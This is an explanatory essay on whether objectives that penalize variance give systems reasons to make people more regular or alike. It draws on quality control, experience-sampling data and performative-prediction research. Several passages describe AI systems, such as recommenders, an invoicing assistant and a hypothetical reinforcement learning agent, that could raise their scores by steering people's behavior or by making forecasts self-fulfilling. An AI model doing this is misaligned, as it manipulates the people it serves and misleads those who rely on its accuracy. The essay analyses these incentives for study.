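# Do objectives that penalize variance push people toward conformity?

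## What a variance penalty is, and whose variance it can penalize

A variance penalty is a term in an objective that lowers the score as some quantity varies more. Designers add one when a good average is not enough. For example, a manufacturer needs parts that fit together, and an investor may prefer a fund that earns a little less but never loses half its value.

For example, a small firm might use a software assistant to prepare invoices for its bookkeeper, and score the assistant on the number of invoices that go out each week, minus a penalty for how much that number varies from week to week. Some of the variation comes from the software. The rest comes from the bookkeeper, who approves drafts in bursts, takes an occasional Friday off and sometimes rewrites the template. The score would rise if the assistant held back finished invoices and released them at an even rate. It would also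 rise if the bookkeeper worked more regularly, which the assistant could encourage through means such as reminders and default settings.

When does an objective that penalizes variance give a system a reason to make people more regular, or more alike? Has anyone observed this happening? Here, an objective gives a system a reason to do something if doing it raises the score, because optimization then tends to find it. The system doesn't need to want anything. Holtman (2020) argued in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* that a penalty on uncertainty gives an agent an incentive to pressure people into being predictable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a related claim about recommender systems.

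Predictability is how well an observer can forecast one person's behavior. Homogenization is people becoming more alike in what they do, choose or produce. Either can rise without the other. For example, a man who eats at six every evening and a woman who eats at nine are both easy to forecast, but their habits differ.

### Basic terms

Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its average. It is the average of the squared differences between each number and that average. Weekly counts of 40, 50 and 60 invoices have an average of 50 and squared differences of 100, 0 and 100, so their variance is about 66.7. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, here about 8.2 invoices.

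An objective is the rule that turns outcomes into a number for a system to raise. The simplest objective with a variance penalty is

score = average − λ × variance

where λ (lambda) sets the price of variation. Suppose one way of working yields the counts above, and another yields an average of only 48 with a variance of 4. At λ = 0.05 the first scores 46.7 and the second 47.8, so the steadier way wins although it sends fewer invoices. Below a λ of about 0.03 the order reverses.

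A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation. The return is the total reward from one episode, a single run of the task. A variance penalty on the return makes training favor policies whose returns differ little from one episode to the next.

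A recommender system ranks products, songs or posts for each user and shows the top ones. Its operators retrain it on what users then choose. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's recommendations influence the choices it is next trained on.

### Four quantities a penalty can attach to

When people contribute to the variation, a variance penalty can apply to any of four quantities, and the choice affects which way it pushes people.

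Between-person variance is the spread of people's own averages around the group average. Penalizing it raises the score when those averages get closer together, so it pushes people to become more alike. It does not reward making anyone's behavior steadier from day to day.

Within-person variance is how much a person's behavior varies around their own average. If an objective penalizes this variance, the score rises when each person settles into a routine, no matter how much the routines differ from person to person.

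An objective may use the variance of all observations pooled together, without separating between-person from within-person variance. Pooled variance is the sum of the two (exactly so if everyone contributes the same number of observations), so it matters which is larger. In *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017) asked 54 employees of an Italian research center, three times a day for six weeks, how they had behaved in the past half hour. For extraversion, on a seven-point scale, the within-person variance was 1.14 and the between-person variance 0.41. Bringing all 54 people to the same average would therefore remove about a quarter of the pooled variance, and holding each person at a constant level would remove the rest.

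Within-person variance was larger than between-person variance for all five traits that Gundogdu and colleagues measured, though for conscientiousness only by 0.57 to 0.44. These are self-ratings from one workplace, nearly all of them from men. *The Experience Sampling Method in Monitoring Social Interactions Among Children and Adolescents*, a review of studies of young people, found a similar pattern. In the nine studies with usable figures, an average of 58% of the variance in social interactions was within-person, with single estimates from 43% to 89%. So a penalty on pooled variance may well reward people more for behaving consistently over time than for behaving like each other, at least for behavior of this sort and if both are equally easy to bring about.

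Forecast error is the gap between what a system predicted and what happened, usually squared and averaged. It differs from within-person variance because some variation is easy to predict. If the bookkeeper sends 80 invoices in the last week of every month and 40 in the other weeks, her output varies, but a system that has learned this pattern makes no error. A penalty on forecast error therefore applies only to variation the system has not learned to predict. The system can reduce its error either by learning to predict better or by steering, which means improving its score by changing people's behavior.

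*Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* cites estimates that a perfect algorithm could predict a person's next location with 70% to 90% certainty, depending on the resolution in time and space. It puts the performance of existing models at 10% to 15% on similar data. If those figures are comparable, most of the error comes from the models, and better models could remove much of it without anyone moving differently. But a large remaining error also leaves more to gain from steering people, if that is easier than improving the models.

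Which variance is penalized also depends on the forecast. If a system predicts everyone's extraversion from the group average, its mean squared error is the whole pooled variance, 1.55 in the Italian data, and making people more alike would lower it. If the system instead uses a separate average for each person, the error falls to 1.14 because it no longer includes the variance between people. Making people more alike would then no longer lower the error, but making each person steadier still would.

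The variance of the total is how much the sum over all people varies, and it depends on whether they move together. For n people who each have variance s², and whose behavior has correlation r between any two of them, it equals

n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²

The first term adds up the individual variances. The second adds r·s² for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different people. A correlation of 0 means that one person's ups and downs have no linear relation to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone's ups and downs match exactly.

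For 100 people with s² = 1, the variance of the total is 100 at r = 0. At r = 0.5 it is 100 + 9,900 × 0.5, or 5,050, even though each person's own variance is unchanged. Halving everyone's own variance would reduce this to 2,525, while removing the correlation would reduce it to 100. A penalty on the variance of the total therefore penalizes people for acting alike, in the sense of departing from their averages at the same moment. The averages do not appear in the formula, so people with identical average habits incur no extra penalty if their deviations are unrelated.

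Electricity networks have a real cost of this type. A transformer that serves a handful of houses must cover their average peak demand plus a margin for irregularity. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1964 sizing rule that sets the required capacity at the mean of collective demand plus λ times its standard deviation. The margin grows when each household's demand is more irregular and when neighbors' irregularities coincide.

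Bailey and colleagues then randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta to three groups. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours. Owners in the second earned the same amount for all home charging and let software stagger it. The third was a control group. The off-peak reward moved charging out of the evening peak. But because everyone was rewarded for the same hours, the cars charged together, and capacity violations more than doubled compared with the peak periods before the experiment. Staggered charging reduced violations at the peak without a matching rise off-peak. The researchers had assigned the cars to hypothetical groups of ten, each sharing a "virtual transformer", so these violations are calculated overloads, not equipment failures. The incentive that made drivers' charging times more alike therefore increased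 the calculated strain on the local network.

### How researchers measure homogenization

Variance suits quantities such as hours or kilowatts. Researchers who study recommender systems use other measures, because choices from a catalog of songs or products are not quantities. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses four such measures.

Individual diversity is how varied the items are that one person consumes. Collective diversity is how evenly the whole population's consumption is spread over items. Barlacchi and colleagues measure both with a Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when every item gets an equal share of consumption and approaches 1 when a single item out of many gets all of it, so a higher Gini means less diversity. They assess concentration by ranking items by popularity and looking at how steeply consumption falls from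 the top. User similarity is the number of items that two people have both consumed, divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed, averaged over all pairs of people.

A small example shows how these can diverge. Four listeners have a catalog of four songs, and each divides four plays equally among the songs they choose. The example uses simple counts instead of the Gini coefficients.

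| | Each plays a different song | All play the same two songs | All play all four songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs per person (individual diversity) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Songs that anyone plays (collective diversity) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of plays for the most popular song (concentration) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| User similarity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the listeners go from a different song each to the same two songs, each listener hears more variety but the group hears less. If they go from all four songs to a different one each, each listener hears less variety and the group becomes as dissimilar as it can be. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep their measures separate for this reason in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* Users can each narrow into a different niche, so less variety for every user does not show that users are converging.

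The split also appears in simulations with realistic data. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners who followed a recommender's suggestions to varying degrees. With Amazon purchase records, heavier reliance on the recommender tended to make each shopper's purchases slightly more diverse, while collective diversity generally fell. User similarity more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. With Last.fm listening records, individual diversity rose sharply with reliance, but user similarity increased by 15% at most. The results depend on the comparison as well as the measure, since individual diversity fell in both datasets when the researchers held reliance fixed and followed the simulated users for two years.

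Each measure has limits. The individual Gini coefficient covers only the items a person consumed, so someone who divides their listening evenly between two songs gets the same value as someone who divides it evenly among two hundred. In the Last.fm simulation, one recommender improved this number mostly by shifting attention among items that listeners already played. Yang and colleagues measure the lists a system shows, not what people pick from them, and lists can converge faster than behavior. None of these measures identifies a cause. The eight recommenders in the Amazon and Last.fm simulations rank items by predicted relevance, with no variance penalty, yet several made users more similar.

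### Three links in the argument

A variance penalty puts pressure on people only if three conditions all hold. Whether it then pushes them toward routine, similarity or staggered timing depends on the quantity it penalizes.

To push people toward conformity, the objective has to penalize variation that comes from people. If the firm deducted points only for variation in the software's processing time, the bookkeeper's irregular Fridays would not affect the score.

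The system also needs a way to influence those people. If a program forecasts a town's electricity demand but its forecasts don't affect what residents see or pay, it cannot reduce its error by changing when they cook. A recommender, by contrast, can affect what its users see every time they open the app.

Finally, influencing people has to take fewer resources than adapting to them as they are. The invoicing assistant could adapt by keeping a buffer of finished invoices, and a utility could adapt by installing a larger transformer. Bailey and colleagues ask whether payments that shift charging can delay grid upgrades at a time when transformers have become more expensive and slower to obtain. Influence also had a drawback in their experiment, because more cars dropped out of the staggered-charging group (20 of 70) than the off-peak group (9 of 70), though software faults probably explain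 part of the difference.

"Cheaper" here means that the objective penalizes it less. If ten reminders a day don't lower the assistant's score, the bookkeeper's annoyance doesn't count, whereas a buffer that delays invoices may lower the score immediately.

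## Manufacturing quality control, and what changes when people are measured

Manufacturers penalized variation long before reward functions existed, and for parts they had good reason. A craftsman can file each shaft to fit its own bearing, but mass production needs interchangeable parts, so that any shaft fits any bearing and a customer can replace a broken one from stock. Small differences between shafts have no benefit, and they slow down assembly.

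Manufacturers stopped trying for perfect uniformity, according to Walter Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939). Shewhart worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories when the telephone system used more than 110,000 kinds of parts. When interchangeable parts were introduced around 1787, makers aimed at exact dimensions, but they found that they couldn't achieve them, didn't need them and couldn't afford to keep trying. By about 1840 they relied on a "go" gauge, which guaranteed a minimum clearance between shaft and bearing, but a shaft could pass and still be loose enough to rattle. With the "go, no-go" gauge of about 1870, makers only had to keep each part between two tolerance limits, and costs fell.

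Tolerance limits are a pass/fail rule. All parts inside the limits count as equally good, however much they vary, and a part outside them costs whatever it takes to scrap or rework it.

### Taguchi's loss function

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer whose methods reached Western industry in the early 1980s, replaced the pass/fail rule with a smooth one:

L = k(y − T)²

Here y is the measured value, T is the target, and k converts squared distance from the target into money. *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* (Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues) gives the example of a 5-ohm resistor with a tolerance of ±0.10 ohm. If a resistor at the limit causes a loss of $0.30, then k is 0.30 / 0.10², or $30 per squared ohm.

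An inspector would pass a resistor of 5.099 ohms and reject one of 5.101, although they are nearly identical. Taguchi's formula gives them similar losses, 29.4 and 30.6 cents. The inspector would pass both a resistor of exactly 5 ohms and one of 5.05, but the formula assigns no loss to the first and 7.5 cents to the second.

*Taguchi Analysis* notes that the square comes from a Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a curve near a point. The loss is at its minimum of zero at the target, so the curve is flat there and the squared term is the first that isn't zero. This justifies the formula for small deviations, but it doesn't show that a deviation ten times as large does a hundred times the harm.

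To get the average loss of a whole process, let μ be the process average and σ² its variance. Any deviation from the target splits into two pieces:

y − T = (y − μ) + (μ − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(y − T)² = (y − μ)² + 2(μ − T)(y − μ) + (μ − T)²

Now average over all the parts. The average of (y − μ)² is the variance, by definition. The average of y − μ is zero, because deviations from an average cancel, so the middle term disappears. What remains is

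expected loss = k[(μ − T)² + σ²]

SPC for Excel's *Taguchi Loss Function* (2026), a tutorial by a training company, illustrates this with a target of 100 and k = $1. An average of 103 costs $9 per unit and a standard deviation of 2 costs $4, so a process with both faults would lose $13 per unit.

A consistent error can be easier to correct than scatter. If every part comes out 3 units too large, someone can adjust the machine once, but scatter may come from a dozen sources. For this reason, Taguchi and a co-author argued that a factory that consistently misses its target is better off than one that hits it haphazardly, according to a summary of their article in *Robust quality* (Cannella, 2001).

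The practical evidence for aiming at the target instead of the specification limits is often anecdotal. Accendo Reliability's *robust system* retells a comparison of transmissions made in the United States, where teams tried to get each unit within specification, and in Japan, where teams tried to get each unit on target. The Japanese transmissions had lower scrap, rework and warranty costs. The factories probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from aiming at the target.

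In Taguchi's approach, variance raises losses mainly when there is a single best value and results can miss it on either side. For qualities where more is better, such as the strength of a cable, the loss is k/y², which falls as strength y rises. Maghsoodloo and colleagues compare five cables with strengths between 1.5 and 1.7 (in thousands of pounds per square inch) with five that range from 1.9 to 7.9. All ten meet the minimum of 1.4. The second group's variance is about 860 times as large, but its average loss is $1,091 per cable, compared with $3,759 for the first group, because its cables are stronger.

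### Common and special causes

A factory that wants less variation has to know which variation it can reduce. In 1924 Shewhart introduced a chart for this purpose. It separates two kinds of variation, which the American statistician W. Edwards Deming later named common-cause and special-cause. Common causes, such as small changes in humidity or raw material, are always present in a process. A special cause is out of the ordinary, such as a broken tool.

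Shewhart called a cause "assignable" if an experiment could find it without costing more than the discovery was worth. A cheaper sensor could therefore turn what was previously unavoidable noise into an assignable cause worth removing.

An engineer plots measurements on a control chart in the order of production, usually as averages of small samples. A center line marks the process average, and control limits lie three standard deviations above and below it. If only common causes are at work and the results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 0.27% of points fall outside the limits by chance, according to *What are Control Charts?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. A point outside the limits is rare enough to justify a search for a special cause. NIST calls the exact threshold arbitrary. A manager who can tolerate more false alarms can choose narrower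 limits.

Control limits come from the past behavior of the process, whereas tolerance limits come from what the customer needs. A part can therefore fall outside the control limits and still be good enough to sell, in which case the engineer ships it and checks the machine.

The order of the results matters as well as their spread. Shewhart charted 204 measurements of electrical insulation in groups of four, in the order of manufacture. The chart showed signs of special causes, which engineers then found and removed. When Shewhart wrote the same numbers on chips, mixed them in a bowl and drew them out one at a time, the chart showed nothing unusual. The variance was identical both times, so a penalty on it would not have distinguished the two orders.

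### Deming's funnel experiment

If nobody finds a special cause, the best response to a bad result is often to do nothing. Deming demonstrated this by dropping a marble through a funnel onto a target. The marble rolls a little before it stops, so it usually misses. The experimenter can leave the funnel alone or move it after each drop according to a rule.

Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces a table in which Deming applied four rules to the same 15 random errors. The totals below are sums of the squared misses in that table. The variances assume that each error is unrelated to the one before, and σ² is the variance with the funnel held still.

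| Rule | Position of the funnel for the next drop | Variance of the landing point | Sum of squared misses in 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the target, always | σ² | 114 |
| 2 | Moved from where it is now by the opposite of the last miss | 2σ² | 310 |
| 3 | As far from the target as the last miss, on the other side | Grows by σ² with every drop | 1,271 |
| 4 | Over the spot where the last marble stopped | Grows by σ² with every drop | 267 |

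Rule 2 looks like common sense. In Deming's table the second marble stops 3 units to the left of the target, so the experimenter moves the funnel 3 units to the right. But the miss was chance, and the next random error happens to be 3 units to the right. The marble lands at 6, where with a stationary funnel it would have landed at 3. In general, each landing point under Rule 2 equals the new error minus the previous one. Two unrelated errors each contribute σ², so the variance doubles, as Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, also report. (In this short run it did worse than double.)

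Under Rule 3, the marble swings from side to side and the swings tend to widen. Under Rule 4, the marble follows a random walk, wandering off because nothing pulls it back to the target. The two variances grow at the same rate, so the large gap between 1,271 and 267 is due to chance in these particular errors. Georgantzas and Orsini compare Rule 4 to on-the-job training in which each new employee trains the next, so small mistakes accumulate.

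Correction does work in some processes. Macgregor (1990) points out in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that the continuous process industries have actively adjusted their processes for decades with excellent results. Whether correction works depends on whether one error helps to predict the next. If successive errors have correlation r, the variance under Rule 2 is 2σ²(1 − r), which is lower than σ² whenever r is above one half. When a process drifts slowly, the last error is a good guide to the next, so correcting for it reduces the variance.

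Managers make the same mistake with people. One example the Deming Institute lists is changing company policy because of the latest employee survey. Deming had another demonstration of this, which Olsen (2007) adapted for the classroom in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*. In the original, blindfolded volunteers play factory workers and use a paddle to scoop red and white beads out of a bin. Each red bead counts as a defect, and the players are promoted or demoted according to what they draw. In Olsen's version, students count the red sweets in a bag, and those with the fewest get a reward while those with the most get a scolding. Nobody has any control over the result. Olsen concludes that quotas and pleading only demoralize people in such a system.

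### Replacing parts with people

*Quality Control Charts*, an early paper on Shewhart's method, mentions workers' psychological and physiological condition alongside humidity, temperature and machine wear as possible reasons why products differ. In that setting, workers are a source of variation in the product. But firms that adopt process management in services and office work also try to reduce variation, and there the measured "product" is often what the person does.

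*Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) uses handwriting as an example of variation. When two people write the letter *a* over and over, neither can make every *a* alike, but each person's letters stay within a recognizable range, and the two ranges differ. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled if past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. By that definition, both writers are already in control, and neither needs to write like the other.

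The law of total variance expresses the same split for any measurement Y taken from several people:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | person)] + Var(E[Y | person])

Here E means an average. The left side is the pooled variance, the first term on the right is the within-person variance, and the second is the between-person variance.

A hypothetical clinic scores its doctors on appointment length, using Taguchi's loss with k = 1 and the same 20-minute target for every doctor. Half of the doctors average 17 minutes and half average 23. The group mean is 20, so the process is on target, and the between-person variance is 3² = 9. Each doctor's appointment lengths have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so the within-person variance is 4.

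| | Between-person part | Within-person part | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common target, doctors as they are | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Common target, each doctor's standard deviation halved | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Common target, every doctor averages 20 minutes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Personal targets of 17 and 23, doctors as they are | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Halving each doctor's standard deviation cuts the within-person variance from 4 to 1, which lowers the penalty by 3. Making all the doctors average 20 minutes lowers it by 9. Giving each doctor a target equal to their own average also lowers it by 9, without changing the length of any appointment.

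The loss therefore penalizes differences between people when they share a target, but not when each person has their own. The formula treats a doctor who averages 23 minutes the same way as the tutorial's machine set 3 units too high. The machine's 3 extra units are a fault, but the doctor's 3 extra minutes may reflect a style of practice or more complicated patients. Whether the extra time causes any harm is a separate question that someone has to answer before choosing the target.

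The savings depend on the invented variances, and in the Italian workplace data on extraversion, the variance within people was larger than the variance between them. Because the formula squares the distance from the target, moving a doctor from an average of 26 minutes to 25 reduces that doctor's loss by 11, while moving another from 21 to 20 reduces it by only 1. Pressing the most unusual people to change therefore reduces the loss most per minute of change, although the Taylor approximation gives the least support for squaring when people are far from the target.

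Control charts raise a similar problem. Suppose the clinic uses one chart for everyone, centered on 20 minutes. If each doctor's own appointment lengths have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, limits set three standard deviations from the center fall at 14 and 26. If the lengths also follow a normal distribution, a doctor who averages 17 minutes will fall outside these limits in about 6.7% of appointments, compared with 0.27% on a personal chart centered on 17. A manager using the shared chart would look for a special cause roughly 25 times as often, even though the doctor is steady and just quicker than average.

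Personal targets still penalize variation in each person's own results, so they still reward routine. They also penalize lasting change. If a doctor who averaged 17 minutes learns a new examination and settles at 19, the expected loss rises by 4 until someone updates the target. Updating it too readily also raises the loss. If the clinic sets each target to the length of the doctor's previous appointment, the expected loss is 8 instead of 4, assuming successive appointments are unrelated, because the target then varies as much as the result.

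### Where the analogy with parts fails

Unlike a machined shaft, a person can mind being held to a target. A doctor who would rather spend 17 minutes with a patient bears some strain in spending 20, and Taguchi's formula has no obvious place for it. Maghsoodloo and colleagues explain that Taguchi counted losses to society as a whole, including customers' time and damage to the environment, but only from the moment a product ships, which leaves out the strain on whoever makes it.

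Suppose the clinic's score also included the squared distance between a doctor's actual average and preferred average, with the same weight as the distance from the target. A doctor who prefers 17 minutes would then have the lowest combined loss at 18.5 minutes, instead of at the 20-minute target as under the original score. Counting the preference weakens the pressure toward the target but doesn't remove it.

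Some human variation is still worth reducing. If a patient needs 50 milligrams of a drug and nurses give anything from 40 to 60, nobody benefits from the variety. But a single target dose for all patients would be wrong, because patients differ. If half of them need 50 milligrams and half need 100, giving everyone the correct dose produces a variance of 625 and no error, while giving everyone 75 produces no variance and a mean squared error of 625. It is worth removing the variation around each patient's correct dose, which doesn't require patients to become more alike.

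Quality engineers can also make a product less sensitive to variation instead of reducing the variation at its source. Taguchi's method of robust design looks for a product that works well under conditions its maker can't control, or can control only at great expense. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* gives the example of an airliner that flies about as well in a thunderstorm as in clear air. It supports Taguchi's aim but criticizes his statistical methods, and shows that a better plan could have replaced one 72-test experiment with 32 tests. For the clinic, a robust design might be a booking system with enough slack that a doctor who takes 23 minutes doesn't keep the next patient waiting. Differences between doctors would then do less harm, without any doctor having to change.

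People also react to being measured. The funnel stays where the experimenter puts it, but a doctor who hears that the last appointment ran 2 minutes over may aim to make the next one 2 minutes shorter. If the manager has also shortened the booking by 2 minutes and the doctor follows both corrections, the aim moves by 4 minutes. If both correct in full after every appointment, the variance grows without limit, whereas under Rule 2, with only one of them correcting, it would only double.

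A doctor can also respond by changing the record. A doctor with a 20-minute target might cut a conversation short, chat until the 20 minutes are up, or type "20" into the form however long the visit took. Any of these lowers the measured variance, but patients see no difference if the doctor changes only the form.

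## Mathematical results on predictors that change the behavior they predict

People react to forecasts as well as to measurements. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic builds up. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use these examples in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* to show that a prediction can help make itself false or true.

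The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose publishing the forecast p leads to the outcome R(p), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R has no jumps, its graph must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast at such a point, called a fixed point, is correct even though it influenced the outcome.

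Machine learning researchers long set this problem aside. In supervised learning, the standard way to build a predictor, developers fit a model to past data and assume that new data will come from the same source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and defines a prediction as performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later checks its model against the loans it made, it uses data that the model helped produce.

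### Learning and steering

Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its performative risk. This is its average error on the data that arise once the model is in use:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on the data that result from using θ

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and the loss is the penalty for a single prediction, such as its squared error. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the behavior that the firm then compares with them.

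The same paper illustrates the consequences with a coin-flip example, restated here in terms of clicks. Suppose one group of users clicks on an item 30% of the time and another group 70% when the model predicts 50% for everyone. Each group's click rate changes by a quarter of the change in its prediction. If the prediction for the second group rises from 50% to 70%, its click rate rises by 5 points, to 75%.

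A firm could fit a model to the existing data once. It could also keep refitting the model to new data until predictions and behavior agree, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. Or it could look for the performative optimum, the model with the lowest performative risk.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate two ways in which a new model θ can achieve a low risk. Let φ be the model already in use, and let R(φ, θ) be the error that θ would make on the behavior that φ produces. Then

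PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The equation holds for any φ because it adds and subtracts R(φ, θ). The first term measures learning, or how well the new model predicts people as they are now. The bracket measures steering, and it is negative if switching to θ changes behavior in a way that makes θ more accurate.

For the two groups of users, with a starting model that predicts 50% for everyone, the terms are as follows (rounded).

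| How the firm chooses its model | Predictions | Resulting click rates | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits existing data once | 30% and 70% | 25% and 75% | 0.210 | −0.020 | 0.190 |
| Refits until nothing changes | 23.3% and 76.7% | 23.3% and 76.7% | 0.214 | −0.036 | 0.179 |
| Minimizes performative risk | 10% and 90% | 20% and 80% | 0.250 | −0.080 | 0.170 |

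The optimum predicts existing behavior no better than a guess of 50% would, and its predictions are still off by 10 percentage points after people have reacted. It has the lowest risk anyway, because click rates of 20% and 80% leave less uncertainty than rates closer to 50%.

The model that minimizes performative risk never has a higher performative risk than the model fitted to existing data, because the firm chooses among all available models, including the fitted one. This guarantee covers only the firm's prediction error, so users may be better or worse off.

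In this example, steering widened the gap between the groups' click rates from 40 points to 60 and made both groups easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues give another example, in which a video platform could reward creators for consistency to make the audience and popularity of their videos easier to forecast. Each creator would vary less, but the channels could remain very different from each other.

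### Performative power

A firm can gain from steering only if it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that any of the firm's available actions could cause. They prove that

PR(fitted model) ≤ PR(optimum) + 4·L·P

where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in a person's data. The factor of 4 has a simple explanation. Any action moves people by at most P on average, so the data under two different models can be at most 2P apart. The error of a given model can then differ by at most 2·L·P between the two datasets. Comparing the fitted model with the optimum means switching datasets once for each, which gives 4·L·P.

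If P is zero, the firm gains nothing by steering and can only learn. The bound is less informative when P is large. In the two-group example, the most extreme predictions would move click rates by 12.5 points, so P is 0.125 and L is 1. The upper bound on the gain is then 0.5, but the actual gain was 0.02. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that the bound needn't be tight.

Their survey describes an experiment that tried to measure this power. Researchers used a browser extension to rearrange search results and found that consistently ranking a site lower could distort traffic at the first position by as much as 66%. This is evidence that a search engine can redirect clicks on a large scale, but the experiment did not test whether the clicks became easier to predict.

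Hardt and colleagues study what makes a firm powerful, using a model in which people change themselves to get a favorable decision. For example, a video creator might adapt a channel to get recommended. The creator will do so if the change costs no more than the value of the recommendation minus the value of the best alternative. If a recommendation is worth $100 a week and there is no alternative, the creator will accept up to $100 worth of extra effort. If another outlet offers $70, the limit falls to $30. If it offers $100, the platform can't induce any change.

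A single rule for everyone leaves some of this power unused. If the platform recommends every channel that posts at least five videos a week, a creator who already posts six has no reason to change, and one who posts a single video may find five too many. If the platform can set a separate requirement for each creator, it can ask each for the largest change they will accept. In this model, full personalization therefore maximizes the platform's performative power.

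Competition has the opposite effect. If two platforms offer the same service, creators choose the one that demands less, so each platform has a reason to undercut the other. At equilibrium, both set the lowest requirement they can without losing money, and each has zero performative power. Similarly, in economics, two competing sellers are enough to push the price down to cost. The proof for platforms assumes that creators switch immediately to the better offer and that each platform applies one threshold to one feature. Real platforms rarely compete this closely, and platforms that collude would together regain a monopolist's power.

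### Pushing behavior toward a forecast

A platform can also make a forecast first and then change behavior to match it. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a fictitious ride-sharing company that wants to sell risk scores for its drivers to an insurer. The two agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The company predicts each driver's app use for the coming week and shares the predictions with the insurer. During the week, it sends more or fewer notifications to push each driver toward the predicted figure. Afterward, the insurer compares the predictions with the drivers' behavior and finds them accurate.

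If the insurer has predicted that a driver will use the app heavily, it sends more notifications until the driver does. This makes some drivers riskier, even though the insurer wants to avoid risky drivers. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that a reinforcement learning agent could run this process if it were rewarded for keeping behavior close to the forecast. They think a data science team might set such a reward maliciously, shortsightedly or by mistake.

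They work out how this changes the expected squared error for people with the same recorded characteristics, such as the same daily driving distance. Without any intervention, the error has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance of the model

Noise is how much these people vary around their true average. Bias is the gap between that average and what the model predicts on average. The variance of the model is how much its prediction would change if developers had trained it on a different sample. If the platform modifies behavior, the error becomes

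error = new noise + (shift + bias)² + variance of the model

where the shift is the average change in behavior that the platform causes. Shmueli and Tafti measure bias as the true average minus the average prediction, so a prediction that is too high has a negative bias.

For example, suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app for 10 minutes per hour on average, but the model predicts 14, so the bias is −4. Let the noise be 9 and the model's variance 1.

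| What the platform does | Noise | (Shift + bias)² | Variance of the model | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 1 | 26 |
| Raises average use by 4 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Raises it by 4 and halves the standard deviation | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Raises it by 10 minutes | 9 | 36 | 1 | 46 |

The platform can make a bad model look accurate by moving drivers to where the model predicted they would be. Shifting their average location by more than twice the model's bias increases the error. Steering also can't remove the model's variance, so it helps little when the model is erratic because it was trained on a small sample. If the model has almost no bias, shifting the average gains little, but the platform could still lower the error by reducing the noise in drivers' behavior.

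Shmueli and Tafti conclude that behavior modification can make people "not only more predictable but also more homogeneous". Their formula supports this for people with the same recorded characteristics. For example, reducing the noise term pulls drivers with the same profile toward a shared average. In their analysis, they label this term "homogeneity of prediction errors" because it determines how much the errors vary from user to user.

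The formula doesn't compare drivers with different profiles. Whether the whole population becomes more alike depends on the model's errors. Suppose two groups use the app for 10 and 20 minutes. If the model predicts 14 and 16 and drivers change their behavior to match, the groups move closer together. If it predicts 5 and 25, they move further apart.

The improvement may also disappear outside the group the company used for its demonstration. If the insurer buys scores for other drivers, whom nobody has pushed toward their forecasts, the error returns to its original level. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar problem as its worst case, in which the people in the sample fulfill the predictions but the wider population defies them. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from the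 world.

### Yes-or-no behavior

Shmueli and Tafti derived their result for quantities such as minutes and left yes-or-no outcomes to future research. Yes-or-no outcomes behave differently because their variance depends on their average. If someone clicks with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. A forecaster who already knows the probability can reduce the error further only if the probability moves toward 0 or 1.

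Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an extreme case in which people follow the forecast almost exactly. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the true probability ends up one percentage point above it, and if it is higher than 50%, one point below. A forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, almost the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an expected squared error of 0.01, because nearly everyone behaves as forecast.

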